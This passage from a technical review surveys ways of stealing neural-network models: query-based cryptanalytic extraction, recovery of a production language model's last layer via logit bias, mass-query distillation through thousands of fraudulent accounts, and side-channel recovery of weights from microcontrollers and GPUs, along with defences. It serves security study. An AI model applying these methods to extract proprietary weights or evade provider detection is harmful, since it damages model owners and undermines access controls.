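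The attacks also assume that the target calculates with 64-bit numbers, because the changes they measure are tiny. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) raises this objection in a study of larger image networks that run in 16-bit arithmetic, and concludes that the published query attacks do not apply to them. A standard 16-bit number has 11 significant bits, so rounding can shift a result by up to about one part in 2,000, which is often more than the change the attacker is trying to measure.

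The attacker can also send any numbers as input. Liu and colleagues searched inputs between −1,000 and 1,000, but a service that accepts only ordinary image files would never pass a negative pixel value to its model.

Other restrictions have loosened. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attack can succeed with only the highest few probabilities, against networks using a variant of ReLU whose slope for negative inputs is learned in training. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* (Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to smooth functions such as GELU, which many language models use. These functions have no sharp kink, but they are almost straight on either side of a narrow curved zone, and the attacker can compare the two straight parts. For several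 of them, the signature was easier to recover than with ReLU. The attacker can also work out which function the network uses, so keeping it secret offers little protection.

Extraction attacks have also begun to work on convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across a whole picture. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses only output labels to attack LeNet-5, a digit reader from the 1990s with about 60,000 parameters. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) present attacks that do not require the attacker to know the network's design beforehand.

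The list of vulnerable designs is growing faster than the size of network an attacker can extract in full. None of these studies recovers the hidden layers of a large language model.

### The last layer of a language model

One layer of a language model is exposed for a simpler reason. At each step the model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, and the last layer multiplies that list by a matrix W to get one logit for each token in the vocabulary:

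z = W · s

Here s has h entries, often a few thousand, while z may have 50,000 or more. All the logit lists therefore lie in a space of only h dimensions, whatever the prompts. An attacker who collects more than h of them can use simple linear algebra to find h and recover W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) did this to commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. For under $20 in queries, they recovered the whole last layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models and confirmed that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, ada's last layer alone has about 50 million numbers, far more than any network in the table above. They also found h for the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost under $2,000. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish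 that value of h. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently estimated it at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

The API did not return full lists of logits (token scores), but it did return the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. It also let customers raise or lower the score of any token they chose, a feature called logit bias. Together, these features let an attacker find scores the API did not return. After the researchers warned them, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. One countermeasure in the paper is to stop customers from using the two features together. This slows the attack but doesn't fully prevent it, because the researchers also found versions that need only logit bias.

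The attack recovers only the model's last layer, because the layers below it are not linear. The last layer reveals the model's width, which helps outsiders estimate the model's size, but it is no use as a language model by itself.

### Copying language models by mass querying

Someone who wants to build a working rival to a language model can train on its answers instead of obtaining its weights. Researchers have long known that this is cheap, but they have disagreed about how much of the model's ability it transfers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its style but gained little on tasks that those answers did not cover well. If so, an attacker has to collect answers for each skill they want. The campaigns that AI companies have since described fit this pattern.

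OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained on outputs of OpenAI's models. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in a February 2026 memo that people linked to DeepSeek had since developed ways to get around its access restrictions, including third-party services that hid where the queries came from.

That same month, Google's threat intelligence group described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini write out its reasoning, which Google normally shows to users only in summary. A student model learns more from worked solutions than from bare answers. Google said it spotted the campaign as it happened and reduced the risk.

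The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company accused three Chinese developers of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The prompts focused on skills such as coding, using software tools, and step-by-step reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

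These figures come from companies with a commercial and political interest in the subject, and the logs behind them are private, so outsiders cannot check who ran the accounts. The statements also do not establish how much the rivals' models improved as a result, since that would require knowing what went into their training. They are better evidence that someone can send millions of queries to a guarded commercial service before the owner stops them.

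### What the interface can hold back

Returning only a label is the oldest proposed defence. In Tramèr and colleagues' experiments, label-only attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as attacks that used probabilities, though the copies still matched their targets on more than 99 per cent of inputs. For deep networks, the label-only figures above suggest that this defence hinders attackers much more. It hinders surrogate training less, and about half of the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues compared include attacks that use labels alone. With language models, the equivalent is to return text without probabilities, which does not hinder mass copying, because the copier wants the text. Leakage from the hardware can also reveal some of the information that the label leaves out.

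In *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja rounded a network's outputs to multiples of 2⁻³¹, about half a billionth. This changed the outputs by only about one part in ten billion, but the original 2020 attack failed completely. The protection depended on the attacker taking very small steps. An attacker measures a slope by dividing the change in output by the distance between two inputs, so a rounding error of half a billionth ruins the result over a distance of a billionth but hardly matters over a thousandth. By measuring over longer distances, the researchers recovered models from rounded outputs. Coarser rounding would force attackers to use still longer distances, until neighbouring kinks distorted the measurement, but honest users would lose precision too.

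A defence built into training has fared no better. TraintoDefend, which Kurian and Aysu introduced in 2025, pushes pairs of neurons towards similar weights so that an attacker cannot easily tell them apart. Existing attacks failed to extract the protected networks within 48 hours. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Breaking TraintoDefend via Adaptive Neuron Clustering in Cryptanalytic Model Extraction* that the neurons' signatures were still measurable, but the attack software had grouped them wrongly. With a better grouping rule, recovery of the protected first layer rose from 0 to 100 per cent on all six networks tested. As with rounding, the first tests had measured resistance to one piece of software, and the defence failed against an attacker who knew about it.

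*Added noise* is less effective if the service draws it fresh for every reply, because an attacker can repeat the query and average the answers. Averaging n replies divides the typical error by √n, so reducing it a thousandfold takes a million repetitions. That would make an already expensive weight-recovery attack impractical, but someone training a surrogate can tolerate noise and may not need to average. Giving the same input the same noise every time prevents averaging over repeated queries, though an attacker can still query nearby inputs.

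Adding noise to an API's outputs protects the model better when the noise is designed to disrupt the training of a surrogate, a copy that an attacker trains on those outputs. In *Prediction Poisoning*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) altered the returned probabilities to mislead such a copy and raised the attacker's error rate by a factor of up to 85. However, a service that wants to keep its answers correct must leave the top label unchanged, so an attacker can avoid the distortion by training on that label alone.

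Rate limits hinder the recovery of a model's weights much more than the copying of its behaviour, and this difference is larger than for any change to the output. At one query per second, the 3 million queries of the 2020 attack would take about five weeks, and the 300 million of Liu and colleagues more than nine years. Even at a thousand per second, 100 billion queries against a label-only service would take over three years. Cryptanalytic papers seldom test their attacks against rate limits, and Wu and colleagues exclude rate limits, query filtering and monitoring from their threat model. Copying a language model needs far fewer queries, and the copier can spread them over many accounts. The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported, spread over 24,000 accounts, average fewer than 700 per account. A busy programmer might send that many in a few weeks, so a limit low enough to stop such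 a campaign would also stop paying customers.

A provider can also monitor queries for signs of extraction. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2019) built PRADA, a detector that checks whether the distances between a client's successive queries follow the distribution expected from ordinary use. It detected every earlier extraction attack they tested, with no false alarms. Those attacks relied on artificial inputs, and an attack that uses natural images is harder to detect. Attackers can also make detection harder by splitting their queries among many accounts, because PRADA analyzes each client separately.

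The companies describe the same contest on a larger scale. Anthropic said that one network reselling access ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Anthropic linked accounts through internet addresses, payment and other request data, and tips from other companies, and has since built classifiers to recognise the patterns. It caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax released the model it was training. But even then, detection can only cut off further answers, because the copier keeps those already collected.

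## What can be learned from the hardware alone

An API provider can log queries and close suspicious accounts, but an attacker who only measures a chip does not appear in those logs. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2026), a survey of side-channel attacks on AI chips, describes such passive measurement as difficult to detect. These measurements reveal a network's architecture fairly easily. Weights are much harder to recover. Researchers have read individual weights from GPUs, but they have recovered whole networks mainly from simple chips running small models.

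### Why a chip's signals depend on its data

A chip stores each bit as a high or low voltage. Changing a bit moves electric charge, which takes energy and produces a changing magnetic field. A calculation that changes many bits therefore draws slightly more power and radiates slightly more strongly than one that changes few.

Attackers predict these differences with two counts. The *Hamming weight* of a number is how many 1s it contains in binary, and the *Hamming distance* between two numbers is how many of their bits differ. If a chip overwrites 00001111 with 00001110, the new value has a Hamming weight of 3 and a Hamming distance of 1 from the old value. Hamming weight suits a simple microcontroller whose data lines return to zero before each instruction, so that each 1 in the new value uses energy. Hamming distance suits a register, a small store inside the processor, where a new value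 directly replaces an old one.

Neither count is enough to identify the number. For example, 12,870 of the 65,536 possible 16-bit values contain exactly eight ones. The signal also includes everything else the chip is doing at that moment, so an attacker has to combine many traces to recover a secret number.

### Why the architecture shows first

An attacker can often read much of a network's architecture from one trace or a few, because layers run one after another and each kind of operation has a characteristic duration and pattern. In *CSI NN*, Batina, Bhasin and colleagues (2019) timed four activation functions on an 8-bit microcontroller. ReLU took about 6 microseconds on average, tanh 185, sigmoid 189 and softmax 814. They could also count a network's six hidden neurons by eye in a trace, because each one appeared as a run of multiplications followed by an activation function.

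The boundaries between layers were harder to see because every layer repeats the same two operations. The researchers found them by checking whether a neuron's multiplications fitted the network's inputs or the outputs of earlier neurons.

GPUs are more complicated, but they also run a network's layers in sequence. *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?* (Maia and Xiao, 2021) recovered the detailed layout of networks running on a GPU by using a $3 magnetic sensor held to its power cable.

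The architecture also contains much less information than the weights. The digit network's layers can be written as "784-128-10", while its 101,632 weights would take up more than 1.6 million bits at 16 bits each. Changing the architecture adds or removes thousands of operations, whereas changing one weight alters a few bit flips at particular moments.

Horváth and colleagues list 12 published physical side-channel attacks that recover only a model's architecture, five of them on GPUs, and only one that recovers weights from a GPU. Every attack on weights in their review either recovers the architecture first or assumes the attacker knows it. The recovered architecture is not always complete, because five of the 12 attacks only pick the best match from a list of known designs.

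Five of the 12 also assume no knowledge of the inputs, so even an attacker who can neither query the model nor see what others send it could use them. The same attacker may learn something about those inputs. Horváth and colleagues list attacks on FPGAs and processors that recovered the silhouette of an input picture from the chip's power use or emissions without knowing the weights. They were also able to count the tokens a language model generated from the hardware's emissions.

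### Recovering weights one at a time

A neuron's output begins as a long sum of products, which a chip builds step by step:

z₁ = w₁x₁

z₂ = z₁ + w₂x₂

z₃ = z₂ + w₃x₃, and so on.

An attacker who knows the inputs x can work on w₁ alone. For each candidate value of w₁, the attacker calculates the expected Hamming weight of z₁ in every run, then looks for the candidate whose Hamming weights correlate most strongly with the measured signal. Once the attacker has w₁, the only unknown in the next step is w₂. Cryptographers developed this method, called correlation power analysis, to steal encryption keys.

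Testing one weight at a time makes the search feasible. A hundred 16-bit weights have 2¹⁶⁰⁰ possible combinations, but an attacker who can test each weight separately has only about 6.6 million candidates to try.

Batina and colleagues used this method on a 32-bit microcontroller. They opened the chip's package and fed the networks known random inputs. Their largest target was a digit reader with four hidden layers of 200 neurons each and about 279,000 weights. The original read 98.16 per cent of test digits correctly, and the copy read 98.15 per cent. They also used about 50,000 traces to copy a small image classifier. The copy's accuracy was 78.11 per cent, compared with 78.47 per cent for the original.

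These copies were approximate, with an average error of about 0.0025 per weight in the digit reader. Batina and colleagues argued that networks can be easier targets than ciphers because they tolerate small errors. An encryption key with one wrong bit is useless, but a network works almost as well with a weight of 0.890625 as with 0.89. They also concluded that the attack scales linearly with the size of the network, but later work on deeper networks contradicts this.

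An attacker can recover a single weight exactly under favourable conditions. In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) recovered all 32 bits of one of the 67 weights in a network on a microcontroller. The attack succeeded 99 per cent of the time with 171 traces and every time with 263 or more. The researchers first had to take 50,000 practice traces on the same board, loaded with weights they knew. They also chose the inputs and attacked the first multiplication, where no earlier weight affects the result.

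### From microcontrollers to GPUs

GPUs are harder to measure because they run many calculations at once, with timing that can vary. *BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023; conference version 2025) reported the first recovery of weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. The targets were two small Nvidia GPUs made for devices such as drones and smart cameras, running a variant of EfficientNet-B0, an image classifier with several million weights. The researchers assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, has an identical device to practise on, and can open the target and put a probe next to the chip.

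The researchers extracted 9,564 parameters, under half a per cent of the network, from the first two layers on the older GPU, which used 16-bit floating-point numbers. On the newer GPU, which used 8-bit integers, they extracted 316 parameters from the first layer. In deeper layers of the 8-bit version, each step of the sum combines four weights, so the attacker would have to test 2³² combinations for each group of four or choose inputs that cancel three of them.

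Collecting traces from the older GPU took ten days, aligning them took another day or two, and each weight then took six minutes to compute. At that rate, five million weights would take one machine about 57 years, although an attacker could divide the work among many machines. The researchers said a full extraction was beyond their own resources but not beyond those of a well-funded company or state.

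Processing several inputs together gave little protection. On the newer GPU, a batch of 16 inputs raised the number of traces needed to recover a weight from about 300,000 to 500,000. Large data-centre GPUs have many more processing units, and the researchers expected an attack on them to require more resources and possibly several probes.

*BarraCUDA* attacked the GPU's general-purpose cores. Large networks mostly run on separate matrix units, called Tensor Cores on Nvidia GPUs, which do even more work in parallel. *Kraken*, by Horvath and colleagues, exploits this parallelism by predicting the combined signal of all the threads that use the same weight, instead of modelling one thread and treating the rest as noise. It recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer image network, typically with 100,000 to 300,000 traces. By combining several moments at which the GPU used the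 same weight, it recovered one weight with only about 10,000 traces.

The attack did not target the second layer, and it relied on chosen inputs. An attacker cannot freely choose a language model's internal input values, because the user's text selects them from a fixed list.

Their measurement through glass at 100 centimetres was much more limited. It targeted the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on a desktop GPU. The researchers assumed the attacker knew the inputs and the first seven weights in each of three matrices, then tried to find the eighth. After two million traces, the correct value ranked first among 5,106 candidates for one matrix, fifth for another and twelfth for the third. They described exploiting the leak as "not yet practical".

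| Study | Hardware | Size of target | Recovered | Inputs | Traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batina and colleagues | Microcontroller | Up to about 279,000 weights | Whole networks, approximately | Known | About 50,000 for the image classifier |
| Fillo and colleagues | Microcontroller | 67 weights | One weight, exactly | Chosen | 263, after 50,000 for practice |
| *BarraCUDA*, 16-bit | Small GPU | Several million weights | 9,564 parameters in two layers | Known | Up to 20 million |
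| *BarraCUDA*, 8-bit | Small GPU | Several million weights | 316 parameters in one layer | Known, or chosen for some layers | Up to 3 million |
| *Kraken*, close range | Small GPU, matrix units | Two-layer network | All 288 weights in the first layer | Chosen | Typically 100,000 to 300,000 |
| *Kraken*, 100 cm | Desktop GPU | About 1 billion weights | One of three weights ranked first | Known, with seven neighbouring weights | 2 million |

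### When the target is a whole trained network

The GPU attacks stopped after a layer or two. The 2026 study *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* tested what happens when an attacker tries to reach the last layer. Three of its eight authors, Horvath, Batina and Yarom, also worked on *BarraCUDA* and *Kraken*.

The researchers simulated the attack, at first without measurement error. Their attacker knows the architecture and the inputs, and reads the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance at every step. The attacker uses each recovered model weight to find the next, so mistakes carry forward as they would in a real theft. Under the same ideal conditions, an attacker can recover a key for AES, the standard encryption cipher, from fewer than ten traces.

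They attacked three trained networks that sort small colour pictures into ten classes.

| Network | Layers | Weights | Accuracy of the original | Noise-free traces for an equally accurate copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | About 550,000 | 84.45% | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million | 92.78% | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million | 92.59% | More than 200,000 |

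The last column shows how many traces are needed to make a copy that classifies as well as the original. Recovering the exact weights was harder. Even with 150,000 perfect traces, the copy of the smallest network had wrong weights in several layers.

The number of layers affected the attack's difficulty much more than the number of weights. ResNet-18 has about as many weights as VGG-11 but almost twice as many layers, and the attack failed on it even with ten times as many traces. That failed attempt would have cost more than $5,000 in rented computing time. Within VGG-11, the attack needed 500 traces for the second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. The researchers describe this growth as exponential in depth, so the linear scaling that Batina and colleagues expected does not hold for deeper networks.

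Rounding is one reason an attacker may be unable to recover exact weights from hardware measurements, and it also hampers API attacks on 16-bit networks. The gap between neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers widens as the numbers grow. Between 8 and 16, it is 1/128, or about 0.0078. Suppose the running sum is 8 and the next input is 0.5. A weight of 0.004 would add 0.002, and a weight of 0.006 would add 0.003. Both amounts are less than half the gap, so the chip rounds the sum back to 8 in either case, and an attacker can't distinguish the two weights by measuring that step, however precisely.

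The attacker then has to find other inputs for which the results differ, which becomes harder as the sum grows. For the second weight in a sum, the true value and its nearest neighbour gave the same result on about half the inputs, and for weights late in a long sum, on nearly all of them. The small network's longest sums had 2,048 products, and some in the other two networks had 4,608. Hamming distance separated the candidates better than Hamming weight did. Copying the small network took 5,000 traces with Hamming distance and 20,000 with Hamming weight.

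The other cause is that data become less varied in deeper layers, and correlation works only if the values change from run to run. A cipher's intermediate values look random, but a classifier has to turn thousands of different cat pictures into the single answer "cat", so its internal values become more alike along the way. ReLU also turns many of them into zeros. If a weight's input is always zero, the weight never affects the sum and the attacker cannot recover it, although the copy works just as well without it.

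Natural pictures preserved more variety in deep layers than the random inputs that earlier attackers had used. *BarraCUDA* used a target with random weights. When the researchers put such weights into the small network, recovery failed completely from the fourth layer or soon after. They concluded that untrained networks are a poor substitute for the trained ones that a thief would want.

### Adding realistic noise

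Even a little noise raised the number of traces needed about a hundredfold. To find a realistic noise level, the researchers simulated the *BarraCUDA* experiment and adjusted the noise until their success rate was consistent with the original result. The best match had a standard deviation of 850, while the Hamming weight of a 16-bit number ranges only from 0 to 16.

In that reconstruction, the attacker recovered 85.76 per cent of the first layer's weights exactly and 76.39 per cent of the second's. But it kept two features of the original experiment that favoured the attacker: the weights were random, and the attacker used the correct earlier weights at every step. The researchers then switched to a trained EfficientNet-B0 and natural images, and let the attacker's mistakes carry forward. With 12.24 million traces, bitwise accuracy, the share of weights recovered exactly, fell to 33.9 per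 cent in the first layer (293 of 864 weights) and 1.74 per cent in the second (5 of 288).

This is strong evidence against extending the *BarraCUDA* attack to a whole network, but it does not rule out better attacks. The noise level is an indirect estimate from one measurement set-up. The simulated attacker also used only one calculation per weight in each trace, while *Kraken* combined several and needed far fewer traces. The study did not test networks that use integers, which might be easier targets because they avoid floating-point rounding.

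### Approximate and partial copies

Most thieves don't need exact weights. The copy of the small network made from 5,000 traces matched the original's accuracy, although many of its weights were slightly wrong. It was also as useful as an exact replica for making adversarial examples.

Small errors do little damage because the network tends to remove them. When the researchers changed one weight by the smallest possible amount, rounding returned more than 80 per cent of the running sums to their original values within a few steps. ReLU removes other errors because it turns every negative number into zero, even if that number is slightly wrong. Rounding therefore hinders exact recovery but helps an inexact copy work.

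One kind of error sharply reduced the copy's accuracy. With 6,000 and 7,000 traces, the attack reversed the signs of all the weights for one of the ten classes. An attacker with a few labelled pictures of each class could spot the failing class and restore the signs.

A partial copy can also be useful. The attacker can tell roughly where recovery fails, because the best candidate for each weight no longer stands out from the others. They can keep the layers recovered up to that point and train the rest on their own data. In all three networks, each additional recovered layer tended to reduce the training data needed to come within about one percentage point of the target's accuracy. It also made adversarial examples from the copy work better on the target. This could make even a failed attack on ResNet-18 worthwhile if the attacker has suitable labelled pictures.

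These savings are relative to exact recovery, and most of the evidence for them comes from noise-free traces. A working copy of the small network took about 200,000 traces at a noise level of 4 and about 400,000 at 8. At 16, 800,000 traces were not enough. The estimated noise level for a real GPU was 850.

### How GPUs can leak when full recovery fails

A GPU leaks if its signal depends measurably on a weight. *Kraken* reports such a dependence in Llama at a distance of 25 centimetres, found by comparing traces in which one weight stayed fixed with traces in which it varied. An attacker who detects a leak must still pick the weight's value from thousands of candidates, then do the same for every other weight in the layer. For the next layer, the attacker no longer knows the inputs directly and has to calculate them from the weights recovered so far.

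The successful GPU experiments covered the early part of this sequence, where the attacker's information is best. They resemble the label-only API attack of 2025, whose tests assumed perfect recovery of the earlier layers. In both cases, the researchers demonstrated a working step but did not show that an attacker could repeat it to the end.

Claims of "full" extraction need the same scrutiny, because what counts as full recovery depends heavily on the network. Mohammadi and colleagues say that NNLeak, a power attack, extracted full models from AI accelerators. Yet according to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, no earlier attack had recovered every layer of a trained network of realistic depth and complexity from an edge device.

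The risk is greatest for small, shallow networks on microcontrollers, since attackers have already made approximate copies of entire networks of this kind. It may also be substantial for a public model adapted with LoRA, because far fewer weights are secret, but no one has yet recovered a complete set of LoRA weights this way. The risk is lowest for large proprietary language models. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and the best noise-free attack failed on a network with 21.

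*BarraCUDA* suggested that a rich attacker could complete the attack with more computers. The newer study makes that doubtful, because rounding and errors from earlier layers remain a problem regardless of computing power. It concludes that better equipment and more traces are unlikely to be enough, and that practical attacks on modern models will need new techniques.

### Hardware countermeasures and their costs

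Nvidia responded to *BarraCUDA* by advising users to prevent physical access. That works in a guarded server room but not for a product the attacker can buy. Horvath and colleagues expect metal shielding to stop the leak at a distance, but an attacker who holds the device can open it and remove the shield.

Other countermeasures change the calculation itself, and most were first used to protect encryption chips. *Shuffling* randomizes the order of independent multiplications in each run. If a neuron has 20 inputs, a given weight is used at its usual point in the sequence in only about one run in 20, so the attacker's predictions match the signal much less often. The chip has to generate a new random order each time, and Batina and colleagues warn that good random-number generators take up a lot of chip area and reduce speed.

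*Masking* hides the values. In a simple version, the chip picks a new random number r for each run and splits a weight w into r and w − r. It then multiplies each part by the input separately:

w · x = r · x + (w − r) · x

When w is split into two parts using integer arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock, each part looks random by itself, so measuring only one reveals nothing about w. The chip has to do at least twice as many multiplications and keep the two results separate. Activation functions add more work because they can't simply be applied to each part. For example, if the parts are 3 and −5, ReLU of their sum is 0, but applying ReLU to each part gives 3 and 0, which add up to 3.

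Batina and colleagues expect masking every neuron to slow a network substantially, and *BarraCUDA* warns that the slowdown may be unacceptable in real-time systems. Attackers of encryption chips have also long known how to defeat masking by combining measurements of both parts of a masked value. *Kraken* used a related method to reduce the number of traces it needed, so a masked network might have to split each weight into more than two parts, which would slow it further.

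For 16-bit floating-point networks, *BarraCUDA* proposes a change with less overhead. A chip normally starts each sum at zero and adds the neuron's bias at the end. If it starts with the bias instead, the attacker has to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of candidates from about 65,000 to more than 4 billion. This makes the search harder but doesn't remove the leak, and it doesn't work for the paper's 8-bit networks, where the bias and the sum have different number formats.

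None of these changes hides the architecture, because the chip still runs the same layers in the same order. Making every activation function take the same time would remove one clue, but the faster functions would have to be slowed to match the slowest. On Batina and colleagues' 8-bit chip, a ReLU that took as long as the average softmax would be more than 130 times slower. Horváth and colleagues also mention circuits built to use the same power whatever the data, such as dual-rail logic, which carries each bit on a pair of wires. This needs a new chip design and considerably more circuitry.

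There is little evidence on how well masking and shuffling protect neural networks. In 2019, Batina and colleagues knew of no public neural-network implementation with side-channel protection. The attacks in Horváth and colleagues' 2024 review all assume an unprotected device, so the published success rates are for undefended hardware. The case for both defences comes largely from their use in ciphers. The need for them is clearest on microcontrollers, where attacks are most advanced, but those chips have the least computing power to spare. Neither defence protects stored weights as they travel from external memory to the chip, because a probe on the memory bus can read them directly unless the chip encrypts them.

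## How API and physical access help each other

An attacker with only API access sees the model's outputs but not the steps that compute them. An attacker who can only measure the chip picks up signals from those steps but usually can't interpret them without knowing the inputs. Published studies show four ways to combine the two kinds of access. Measurements can reveal scores that the API hides, supply facts that query attacks usually assume, or break one large problem into smaller ones. Queries provide the known inputs that most measurement attacks need.

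### Reading scores that the interface hides

A device that reports only a label still calculates a score for every possible answer, because it has to find the highest. Someone measuring the processor during that calculation may be able to read the scores.

Coqueret, Carbone and two co-authors tested this in *When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence*. Their target was a microcontroller that read handwritten digits, and their goal was to alter a picture so that the device misread it. A common way to find such alterations is to nudge each pixel up and down and watch how a score s responds. If x is the picture, h the size of the nudge, and eᵢ a picture in which only pixel i is lit, the pixel's effect is approximately

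[ s(x + h·eᵢ) − s(x − h·eᵢ) ] / 2h

This doesn't work if the API returns only labels. Suppose the model gives a picture a score of 9 for "3" and 2 for "8". A small change to the picture that helps the attacker might move the scores to 8.9 and 2.1, but the label would still be "3", so the attacker would see no difference.

The researchers recovered the logits from the chip's electromagnetic emissions during the softmax step. Most classifiers end in softmax, so the attacker did not need to know the rest of the architecture. The logits were also easier to identify than typical weights because the device stored them as 8-bit integers, which have only 256 possible values.

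The attacker needed to know which software library the device used and needed an identical device to practise on. The researchers recorded 1.9 million practice traces and trained a small neural network to read logits from them. The network then recovered all ten of the target's logits within five traces of the same input. A simpler statistical method failed to recover one of the ten. The attacker only has to practise once, since the same trained network should work on other models that run the same library on the same chip.

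The search for a picture that fools the model could take 10,000 steps. Each step used five traces from the victim's device, so one picture could require up to 50,000 traces, and sometimes the search still failed.

The researchers compared their attack with one that used a surrogate of the same architecture, trained on labels from the device. Of the pictures that fooled the surrogate, only 56.6 per cent also fooled the target, compared with 100 per cent of those made with the recovered logits. The 100 per cent is guaranteed, because the search with recovered logits runs on the target itself and produces a picture only when it succeeds, so the figure does not show how often the search succeeds. The surrogate attack needed only 6,000 queries, and its pictures were less distorted, with an average change of 5.80 compared with 7.54.

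The study also leaves for future work a comparison with the most relevant alternative, a search that needs only labels. Such searches follow the decision boundary. NIST gives a figure of fewer than 1,000 queries for a typical query-only search, so a label-only search may also need few. It is therefore unclear how much the leak helps an attacker who can already see the labels. An attacker who sees no output gains more, because the recovered logits also reveal the label.

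Coqueret and his co-authors suggest that an attacker could also use recovered logits to steal the model. They did not test this, and the published methods of solving for weights need far more precise outputs than 8-bit integers. Training a surrogate model tolerates coarse scores much better.

### Supplying facts that query attacks assume

Studies of surrogate training often assume the attacker already knows some facts about the target, such as its input image size. *Precise Extraction of Deep Learning Models via Side-Channel Attacks on Edge/Endpoint Devices* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2024) examined which of these facts would be worth getting from the hardware.

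They trained image classifiers to work with pictures 32, 64, 128 or 224 pixels wide. They tried to copy each classifier with surrogates that took each of the four image sizes, using 60,000 queries per copy. With three classification tasks, two sources of query pictures and two ways of preparing the test pictures, this gave 48 comparisons. The surrogate with the same image size as the original classifier was the most accurate in 44 of them.

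Input size matters because the target resizes each picture before classifying it. Suppose the target works at 32 pixels and the surrogate at 224. The target may misclassify a blurred sparrow as a finch, and the surrogate then trains on a sharp picture of a sparrow labeled "finch". If the surrogate's input size is smaller than the target's, it trains on pictures that lack details the target used. On average, relative accuracy (the surrogate's accuracy as a percentage of the target's) fell by 24 points when the surrogate's input size was too large and by 43 points when it was too small.

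Knowing the model's size can also save queries. In some cases, a copy of the right size made with 30,000 queries was better than one of the wrong size made with 90,000.

The exact architecture mattered much less. When the target was VGG-19, a surrogate with the same architecture reached 90 per cent of the target's accuracy on indoor scenes and 93 per cent on everyday objects. A surrogate based on ResNet-101, a much deeper network of a different design, reached 90 and 94 per cent. Architecture is what an attacker can learn most easily from hardware, but an attacker training a surrogate may do just as well by choosing a sufficiently complex network. Knowing the architecture helps more in solving for the weights, since most attacks of that kind start from a known architecture.

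Lee and colleagues adapted *Cache Telepathy* to estimate the picture size. Their program ran on the same processor as the target and used cache timing to count the loops in its matrix multiplications. This is physical access through software, with no probe. For a 128-pixel target, the program estimated a size of 129. A surrogate built to that size reached 87 per cent of the target's accuracy at recognising bird species, while a 32-pixel surrogate reached 15 per cent. The study's headline claim of results "up to 5.8 times better" comes from this ratio.

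The claim uses the worst of the wrong sizes as the baseline for an attacker with no information. Such an attacker would more likely try 224 pixels, a common size for these networks, and in the same experiment a 224-pixel surrogate also reached 87 per cent. On the other two tasks, the leaked size reached 99 and 96 per cent, compared with 94 and 97 per cent for 224 pixels. For this target, the leak gained the attacker at most five percentage points over a sensible guess.

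Knowing the target's input size would help an attacker far more if that size were unusual. When the target worked at 32 pixels, 224-pixel surrogates reached only 14 to 28 per cent of its accuracy on full-size test pictures, while 32-pixel surrogates reached 83 to 96 per cent. Lee and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries several common sizes and keeps the best surrogate.

### Splitting a network into smaller problems

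An attacker who wants to solve for a network's weights looks for inputs at which a neuron switches on or off. The API's answer combines the effects of all the neurons, so the attacker has to work out which neuron caused each change. If the answer is only a label, the attacker can't see most of the changes.

Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues (2024), in *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks*, observed the switching in the hardware instead. Their attacker knows the architecture, can send any input to a microcontroller, and receives only labels in return, but can also record the chip's electromagnetic emissions. The final version of the paper appeared in 2026, after a preprint titled *A Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Non-Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks*.

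The attacker only needs the recordings to tell whether two inputs leave a given neuron in the same state, which is much easier than picking one weight from thousands of candidates. The device's protection against timing attacks made it easier still. Its software always computes ReLU in the same number of steps and combines each value with a mask of either 32 ones or 32 zeros. This removes the timing difference, but the two masks differ in Hamming weight as much as 32-bit numbers can. The traces therefore tend to fall into two groups, which the attacker can separate without a practice device.

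At the point where a neuron switches, its total input is zero:

w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b = 0

Each such point gives a linear equation in that neuron's weights and bias, and enough equations determine the neuron's signature. The signs are also easier to find than in the 2020 query attack, which tried many combinations. The traces show which neurons are in the same state, so only one choice remains for the whole layer.

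Between one set of ReLUs and the next, the network only multiplies and adds. The attacker can therefore treat each stretch as a separate linear problem, even if it contains pooling, a step that averages neighbouring values. At the time, query-only attacks could not handle such layers. Coqueret and colleagues report these results for two networks that sort small colour pictures into ten classes:

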